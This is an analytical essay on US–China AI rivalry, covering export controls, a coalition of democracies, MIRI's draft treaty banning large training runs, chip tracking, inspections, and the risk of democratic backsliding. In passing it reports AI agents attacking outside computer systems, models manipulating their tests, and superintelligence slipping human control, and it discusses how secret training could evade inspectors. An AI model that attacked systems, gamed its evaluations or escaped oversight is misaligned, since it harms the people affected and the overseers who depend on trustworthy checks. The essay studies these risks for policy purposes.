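In January, Amodei described himself as "a skeptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI". His main exception was biological weapons, where he saw some chance of global restraint because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He also wanted an international taboo against the worst uses of AI for repression, and thought some of them should count as crimes against humanity.

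In May, Anthropic argued more firmly that a democratic lead must come first. Its paper *2028* (2026), on competition between the United States and China, calls such a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states. The company supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought the talks would go best while the United States was far ahead.

By September, Amodei was more open to a wider agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. He proposed three steps: (1) outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's, (2) companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and (3) democratic governments would then try to coordinate with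 authoritarian ones. The third step depends on how much coordination is possible and whether the parties can verify compliance.

Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order, which leaves room for talks with China before the democracies have agreed among themselves. But he still wanted America to stay ahead. In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he expected his proposed restrictions to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". His estimate of the danger from uncontrolled AI had changed, but his view of the Chinese government was much the same.

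### How the policies should turn a lead into an agreement

Export controls are the main tool. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, so Chinese companies have less compute to train models and run experiments. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to these products the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei expects the critical years for AI to arrive while China is still several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips.

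An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its chip restrictions. But enforcement has had gaps. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies have trained models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The November rules on overseas data centres address such training abroad.

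Controls could help negotiations by giving the United States something to trade and by making a secret Chinese training run harder to equip. But these uses conflict with keeping the lead. Relaxing the controls in return for a treaty could let China catch up faster, while never relaxing them would give Chinese companies more reason to build a chip industry that American officials could neither restrict nor easily monitor. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chips well before the controls, and sees little evidence that it will soon catch up.

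Controls also cost money. Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, favors a policy between complete containment and complete cooperation. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026), he warns that a sharp break with the whole Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

The second policy is security against theft. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copied them could have the model without paying to train it. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and wants Congress to make clear that it is illegal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends testing security measures for weights in a government facility. Good security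 would let the leading country slow down for safety work without a rival catching up through theft. It would also stop a government from signing a limit on training and then stealing the model it had promised not to build.

The third policy is a coalition of democracies. In Amodei's plan, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety tests, defend one another against AI attacks and reject AI-powered repression. Close allies would join first, and other countries could join later if they met the standards. A treaty might develop from rules the members had already tried, and outside countries would have to negotiate with the group as a whole.

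The weakness of this design is that the most dangerous countries may stay outside the coalition. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that an AI-designed biological weapon or a loss of control over AI would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but until China joined, the coalition could not limit Chinese frontier models.

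Offers to share benefits are meant to bring in those outsiders. Amodei mentions faster medical approvals, so that new drugs reach every member sooner, and help for developing countries in using AI. A government that received these benefits would risk losing them by cheating. The offer is most valuable to poorer countries with no frontier AI companies and least valuable to China, which can build much of what it would receive.

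### Would China be dangerous abroad, and would a lead last?

One objection is that repression at home does not imply danger abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. It argues that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive, since "authoritarian" describes only how a government treats its own population. The distinction is useful, and many autocracies have left their neighbours alone. But foreign governments would still have to worry about a regime whose intentions could change without any domestic body able to stop it. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese government of hacking governments and companies abroad, so the concern is not based only on its domestic record.

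The American lead may be too short for this strategy. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but stressed that the estimate was uncertain. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. A rival that cheated undetected for six months might erase the current lead, but probably not the larger one. The strategy therefore depends on quickly gaining a much larger lead over companies that have so far stayed close.

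AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. This makes a slowdown less risky than it first appears, and it means that racing ahead also helps China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) supports the idea that the United States can slow down and stay ahead, provided that it makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

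It is also unclear what the lead would have to consist of. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. Anthropic partly concedes the point, because it thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make those other strengths irrelevant. Building such AI first would not protect the United States without that control.

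### Why the pursuit of dominance could prevent an agreement

A lead large enough to reassure Americans would alarm the Chinese government. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right that nuclear weapons and ordinary defences might fail against better AI, China's leaders have the same reason to fear an American lead as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. China could try to catch up by smuggling more chips, stealing models and cutting safety work, or it could even attack American data centres.

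The promise to share benefits also becomes harder to believe as the lead grows. In the earlier example, the Chinese government expected 10 from racing and the agreement offered 30. Suppose the Chinese government sees a one in four chance that a dominant United States would keep its word. The offer is then worth 7.5, and racing is the better choice. The United States could make its promise more credible by delivering some benefits early or by admitting inspectors to its own data centres, but it would have to give up part of its advantage.

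Amodei's terms are harder for China to accept than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner offered noninterference, while Amodei's January essay supports helping democratic intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy once AI is powerful enough. To join his coalition, the Communist Party would have to give up tools it uses to stay in power. There are good moral reasons for these aims, but a government is unlikely to open its most secret facilities to inspection if it suspects its negotiating partner wants to replace it.

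An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the same newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, also reacted in a blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone, and felt he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race".

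*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such hostile descriptions. But Xi agreed to a regular AI dialogue with Trump later that month, so Amodei's essay did not stop the two governments from talking. Talking is much easier than accepting limits, though, and neither government has yet had to decide whether to accept a binding one.

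The United States can negotiate while it is still building a lead. The Center for American Progress wanted the two countries to explore pacing at their first dialogue. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by researchers from the Institute for Progress, proposes extending the American lead, partly for leverage, while developing verification technology for countries that distrust each other and using the existing dialogue to prepare it. This seems more sensible than waiting, because inspection methods take time to develop and the lead might disappear before they are ready.

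### How the warning serves American companies

Fear of China has been useful to American AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang bought it the day after attending Trump's inauguration. The investor Marc Andreessen used a similar warning to oppose safety regulation. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI by the time he published his essays.

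In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) accepts that Anthropic's warning deserves to be taken seriously, but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Anthropic would gain from several of the policies it recommends, including limits on Chinese competitors, action against distillation and government support for American AI exports. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the few companies leading the frontier are all American. That outcome would reduce the concentration of power in authoritarian states but increase it in a small group of American companies.

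However, Amodei does not seem to act purely out of self-interest. He wants the government to be able to block his own company's models, and he has committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. The company also loses customers by refusing to serve businesses majority-owned by entities in China and other restricted regions, wherever those businesses are based. American companies also have conflicting interests in export controls, which protect Anthropic from competition but reduce Nvidia's sales.

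Anthropic estimates the size of the lead, but it is also a competitor in the race and a complainant in the dispute over distillation. Its commercial motive does not show that the argument is wrong, but it is a reason to check the facts behind it. A government would need its own estimate of how large the lead is and how long it could last before delaying an agreement in order to widen it.

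## The case that verified agreements can hold whatever the regime

Other researchers think the United States does not need a decisive lead, or a different government in Beijing, before it signs a limit on AI. They argue that superintelligence beyond human control would ruin dictators and elected presidents alike, so both have a selfish reason to prevent it. Training a frontier model also takes so many chips and so much electricity that each government could check whether the other was keeping its promise instead of trusting it.

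### Why a ruler might want a limit

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, argues that superintelligent systems would pursue their own goals, unlike nuclear weapons, whose owners decide how they are used, and that nobody yet knows how to keep control of such systems.

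In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation could lead even strategic rivals to cooperate. But he also quotes Trump's remark in July that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." If Trump believes that, he must expect to control what American companies build.

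Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a smaller agreement. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks the two governments need to agree only on what would be a catastrophe and on the warning signs that should make developers slow down or pause, not on privacy, censorship or military AI. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. Governments might accept this more easily than a permanent speed limit. However, only the developer would know that its model had tried to fool a test, whereas a foreign government might notice a jump in compute use from outside.

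Self-interest favours restraint only if the ruler thinks that losing control is likely enough, or bad enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler values superintelligence under their own control at 100, no superintelligence at zero and a loss of control at −1,000. Building it is attractive only if the ruler puts the chance of keeping control above about 91%. If the ruler rates a loss of control at −100, a chance above 50% is enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If rulers put the chance of losing control at 10%, one who rated that loss at −1,000 would narrowly decide against building, while one who rated it at −100 would go ahead.

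A confident adviser could therefore undo the argument. Personalist rulers may be especially exposed to this because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news, though elected leaders also listen to companies with a financial stake. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development, but they expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk.

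A ruler who fears superintelligence may still race to build it if a rival seems about to do so anyway, because holding back would then protect nobody. Shared fear can make rulers want an agreement, but they need verification to keep to it safely.

### When cheating would pay

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better strategy. How much detection is enough depends on what a cheater stands to gain and lose.

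Suppose a ruler gains G by cheating undetected, loses L if caught, and gets nothing by complying. If p is the chance of detection, cheating yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, so the ruler does better by complying once p is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 30 (again, invented numbers), inspectors need to catch just over 25% of attempts.

A ruler whom courts and voters cannot remove may be able to pass most of the loss on to the public. If that cuts the ruler's own loss, L, to 5, the required chance of detection rises to 67%. To hold whatever the regime, an agreement would therefore need stronger inspections, or penalties that reach the ruler directly, such as the loss of chips the security services use. Rewards for compliance also help. If complying is worth 5 to this ruler, the required chance of detection falls from 67% to 33%.

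Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the first example, if the other government punished only half the violations it found, the required chance of detection would double to 50%. If it punished only one in five, even certain detection would not deter a cheater.

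The calculation fails if success makes punishment impossible. A ruler who obtained a superintelligence that obeyed orders might have nothing to fear from sanctions or bombers, and if it obeyed nobody, punishing the ruler would be pointless. Inspectors would therefore have to discover the project before it finished. Daley (2026) cautions in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a banned training run after someone has copied the finished model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

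The chance of catching a secret project depends on how long the project takes as well as on the quality of inspection. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding a project each month, they would have a 26% chance of catching one that took six months, but only a 10% chance of catching one that took two. An agreement can improve those odds by keeping unmonitored chips so scarce that secret training takes a long time.

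### Who would join the MIRI agreement and what it would ban

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation known for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They have written a complete draft treaty for governments that do not trust each other. It would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

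The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Scher and colleagues think both countries are essential. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

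Other countries would join partly to get AI chips, which members could not normally sell to outsiders. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day. In an emergency, its head could change the limits for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan could help authoritarian governments, but they expect continuing the race to pose more of that danger.

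The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on a permitted list. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

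These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a wide safety margin because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but compute is easier to measure.

### Finding the chips

Every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. But members would have to update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

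The limit of 16 is meant to slow secret training. A cluster of that size could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that large clusters are much faster but also much easier to find.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
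| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The last date conflicts with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to find all clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities. The two-year timetable seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

Satellites can identify large data centres by their size, electrical substations and waste heat. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips draw 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires power lines that are hard to hide. Miotti points out that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates using only free satellite images. Inspectors could also visit other sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone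 had secretly converted one.

None of this would reveal 16 chips in an office. They draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find small clusters, governments would have to search sales records, interview technicians, infiltrate smuggling networks and encourage whistleblowers by offering them asylum. A government could use these methods against a private company that was hiding chips, but foreign inspectors would have a harder time if the government itself was hiding the chips.

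New chips are easier to track, because the industry depends on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Monitors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making such chips. The monitors would also need access to China's own chip factories.

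Chips that have already disappeared are a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If Chinese authorities recovered 99% of 100,000, the remaining 1,000 chips could still complete a banned training run in 12 days.

### Checking what chips and researchers are doing

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. The draft permits inference (running a finished model) but restricts training. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

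Tracking devices inside the chips might eventually replace some inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices that resist government tampering would take two to five years to develop. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that much simpler methods would be enough for now. Inspectors would work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware, which would make a banned training run as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in view of air-traffic control. The comparison fits a well-known company better than a secret military site. The MIRI draft allows less physical access to sensitive government facilities, which would make it easier for governments to sign but also to cheat.

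Research is harder to monitor than chips because it can be done without a large building or a power line. The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or more capable. Without such a ban, the compute limits would soon become ineffective, since the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, training that took two years on 16 H100s would take nine days on the same chips.

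American and Chinese officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed.

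The draft's distinction between training and inference has also become less reliable. In August 2025, it seemed to Scher and colleagues that existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's growing contribution to its own development as a reason to slow down. A company could now do some forbidden research by running a permitted model. To stop this, inspectors would need to know what people were asking models to do, which would be far more intrusive than checking whether chips were being used for training.

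The agreement also would not stop a government from using permitted AI on its own people. Sorting through messages and identifying faces in a crowd are inference tasks that an existing model can do. A ruler could use every declared chip for surveillance and still pass each inspection.

### What would happen to a cheater

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a surprise inspection, known as a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

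However, the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft relies instead on each power's intelligence agencies. It would require the technical body to give both governments everything it learned, and would bar each government from interfering with the other's satellites.

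The same veto weakens the ordinary penalties, which include closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and a call for sanctions. The draft therefore lets any member take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member should use force only as a last resort, explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat is over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

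This clause could make L very large in the compliance calculation, even for a ruler who did not care about sanctions. But Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 bombing of Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be much harder to believe, so the penalty would least deter the two countries that matter most.

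A country could also leave openly, but it would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving is difficult to prevent. They mention several stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries.

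Such measures would help most after a change of regime. In the example at the start, where a president dismantled the courts in the fourth year of a treaty, the other government could stop renewing the licences without having to decide whether to believe the new regime. But few governments would want to give a rival the power to switch off computers that their hospitals, banks and armies might depend on.

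### Why inspections can reveal too much

Inspectors who look for cheating may also learn things that would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. An agreement must let one side detect cheating without giving it so much information that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

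Their mathematical model partly supports the case for verified agreements. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The state could admit more inspectors until cheating was no longer worth the risk. Neither side would need to trust the other or approve of how it was governed.

Agreement becomes difficult when giving inspectors more access makes the inspected state less secure. Suppose deterring violations requires a 60% chance of detection, but a government can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance. No agreement would satisfy both sides. If better equipment raised the chance of detection that the government could safely allow to 70%, any agreement that provided a 60% to 70% chance would work.

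Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how inspections can threaten a dictator's safety. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, explain that he feared for his life. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

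Democracies have resisted inspections too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces because they would have exposed how weak its defences were. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build and spies could easily see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same terms.

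The United States devised a sensor to help verify the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. It could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. A comparable device for AI would show whether a computing cluster had broken the agreed training limit without revealing anything else about its work.

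Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, doubts that engineers can yet build a system this discreet that would withstand a hostile government. The same data centre may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. An inspector who measured its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly a country could mobilise its compute and which sites did secret work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses complicates arms control. Daley draws on its comparison between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but it can be hard to tell what it is being used for, as with a fermenter.

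Better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes judging any new tool by how much it helps states watch each other without cooperation, how well they can control the information it collects, and how it affects concealment. With AI, analysts could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and job advertisements to infer a rival's plans. Daley expects the inspected government to respond by releasing less data. The other side would then be less certain about compliance and demand more access, which would further increase the fear of spying.

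Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the type of regime still matters, because a closed state has more secrets for inspectors to stumble upon, especially if its data centres serve the police and security services. China's government could intend to keep an agreement and still refuse the inspections needed to prove that it was doing so. A neutral inspectorate might help if both sides trusted it, but the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq would make that trust hard to win.

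According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Negotiators may therefore get a chance when a partner looks least predictable.

### How governments could phase it in

Scher and colleagues recognise that no government would sign their treaty today, so they sketch six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on essential services, and both countries would begin tracking chips. In the second, they would open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential lists of data centres and powerful systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspection methods in the third stage, and bring the treaty into force in the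 fourth. The last two stages would be for making superintelligence safe and then building it.

The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 cover only a small part of the first two stages. Neither government has publicly committed to exchanging lists of data centres or giving notice of training runs. Both steps would be useful even if a ban never followed, because inspectors could compare a declared list with satellite images and learn how honest the government had been.

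China already has some of the administrative systems it would need to enforce an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes its AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. An autocracy may be able to impose a limit on its companies faster than a democracy whose companies can sue. But its ability to control companies is little evidence of whether it would restrain its own military projects.

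The two sides would also have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements that could not have been made by any instrument. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspection.

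Scientists from several countries later spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants similar joint trials for AI, in short rounds that could begin unofficially before anyone agrees on a treaty. The AI trials would have to move much faster, because Miotti warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips could make large data centres unnecessary within a few years, leaving inspectors with little to find.

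## The case that the danger includes democracies that turn authoritarian

The plan for a democratic lead assumes that the leading country will still be a democracy when it uses the lead. If its government has escaped the control of courts and voters by then, the world's best AI will belong to the kind of regime the plan's supporters feared. *Don't Tread on Me*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warns that authoritarian AI need not come from Beijing because "it can emerge in Washington through complacency, elite ambition, or democratic decay". According to the paper, AI can entrench a country's drift away from democracy in the way its government works, though it does not cause the drift.

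### How a lead could outlast the democracy that won it

Suppose the United States follows Amodei's advice and opens a two-year lead over China. US allies supply it with chips and chipmaking machines, deny both to China, and rent American models instead of building their own. The US government moves the most capable systems to a few guarded sites to prevent theft, and the president's office decides who may use them.

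A later president refuses to tell Congress how government agencies are using these systems. Congress could cut off funding, but the president's party controls both chambers. A judge orders the agencies to hand over their records. Officials reply that the records are secret, and by the time the Supreme Court rules, the agencies have moved to newer systems that the order does not cover. All this happens without a coup or a broken promise to US allies.

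The allies joined because they expected American institutions to restrain the president, but they have no right to enforce the American constitution. They would have the most leverage at the start, before they had much reason to use it. The Netherlands could stop servicing ASML's machines and Taiwan could withhold chips, which would hurt the United States while it still needed new hardware. Once the American lead was decisive, these threats would matter little, and the president could respond by cutting off the allies' access to American models.

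A long lead also gives the leading country more time to change. *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, finds that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Elections were often the turning point, although some of these countries did not become full democracies again.

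AI could make the loss of democracy more likely to last by preventing such recoveries. Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance each year of sliding into autocracy (an invented number). Over 20 years, its chance of at least one slide is about 33%. If it recovers from 70% of slides, its chance of a lasting loss of democracy in that time is only about 11%. If the government could use AI to block every recovery, that chance would triple to 33%, even though the country was no more likely to start sliding.

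### Whether power over rivals is also power at home

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the case for racing to build advanced AI to argue against racing. The title refers to proposals for a huge American project to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in November 2024.

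Katzke, of the research organisation Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of Oxford University, accept for the sake of argument two assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of the system would be disastrous for the country that built it. Even if the project succeeded, it could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

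The argument is that a system that could overpower the Chinese armed forces could also overpower American institutions. Whoever controlled it, in practice a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would gain the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign rivals. A coup would be much more likely to succeed. Democracy would depend on the "goodwill and competence" of those few people, unless the system put constitutional principles above its operators' orders.

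Katzke and Futerman think a race would make such safeguards less likely. Designing them takes time and requires work in law and political philosophy as well as engineering. A rushed project would leave little time for this, and a secret one would shut out most of the legislators, judges and journalists who might object. Secrecy kept most members of Congress from knowing what they were paying for in the original Manhattan Project, but it did not stop Soviet spies from obtaining key information about the bomb.

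The risk that a democracy turns authoritarian can change whether it should race to build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, a government concerned only with survival would build it. Suppose there is also a 15% chance that the people who control a successful American system use it to end democracy. The total risk from building it rises to 23.5%, and holding back becomes the better choice. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate this chance. The 15% is invented for illustration, and any figure above about 11% would give the same result.

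An advantage over foreign armies does not necessarily give a leader more power at home. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and stayed far ahead of the Soviet Union for years afterwards. Yet when the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, he gave them back, because a nuclear arsenal is no help in a dispute with judges or steelworkers. If advanced AI mainly helped a country track submarines or shoot down missiles, it would not give a president much power over Congress either.

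Superintelligence would be more useful at home than any existing weapon because it would be general. A system that could plan a war could also run a ministry, watch the opposition and look for gaps in the law. The inference from power abroad to power at home is therefore much stronger for superintelligence, but it still holds only if a small group can direct the system alone. If several companies had comparable systems, or if the most dangerous uses needed approval from more than one branch of government, the country could be dominant abroad without anyone being dominant at home. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to fear that a race would centralise control, but they do not show that this is inevitable.

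They conclude that both countries should agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too, so even quite weak verification could be enough.

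However, this model treats each state as a single person. The end of democracy would be a terrible loss for Americans, but not for a president who gained permanent power from it. If that president valued winning the race at 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever China did. The danger to democracy should make a country want an agreement, but it could lead a president who is already escaping democratic limits to want to break one. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore a good reason to sign early, while the people deciding would still suffer the loss along with everyone else.

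### How the United States and China score on democracy

The leading AI power has recently become less democratic, according to the two best-known ratings. V-Dem combines the judgements of more than 4,200 country experts into scores from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, and its Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law and how well courts and the legislature limit the executive. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) awards points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties.

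| Measure | United States, 2024 | United States, 2025 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Electoral Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Freedom in the World (out of 100) | 84 | 81 | 9 |

The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on the Liberal Democracy Index in one year, while China ranks 171st. Nord and colleagues still count the United States as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal one. They report that a similar decline took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India and Turkey.

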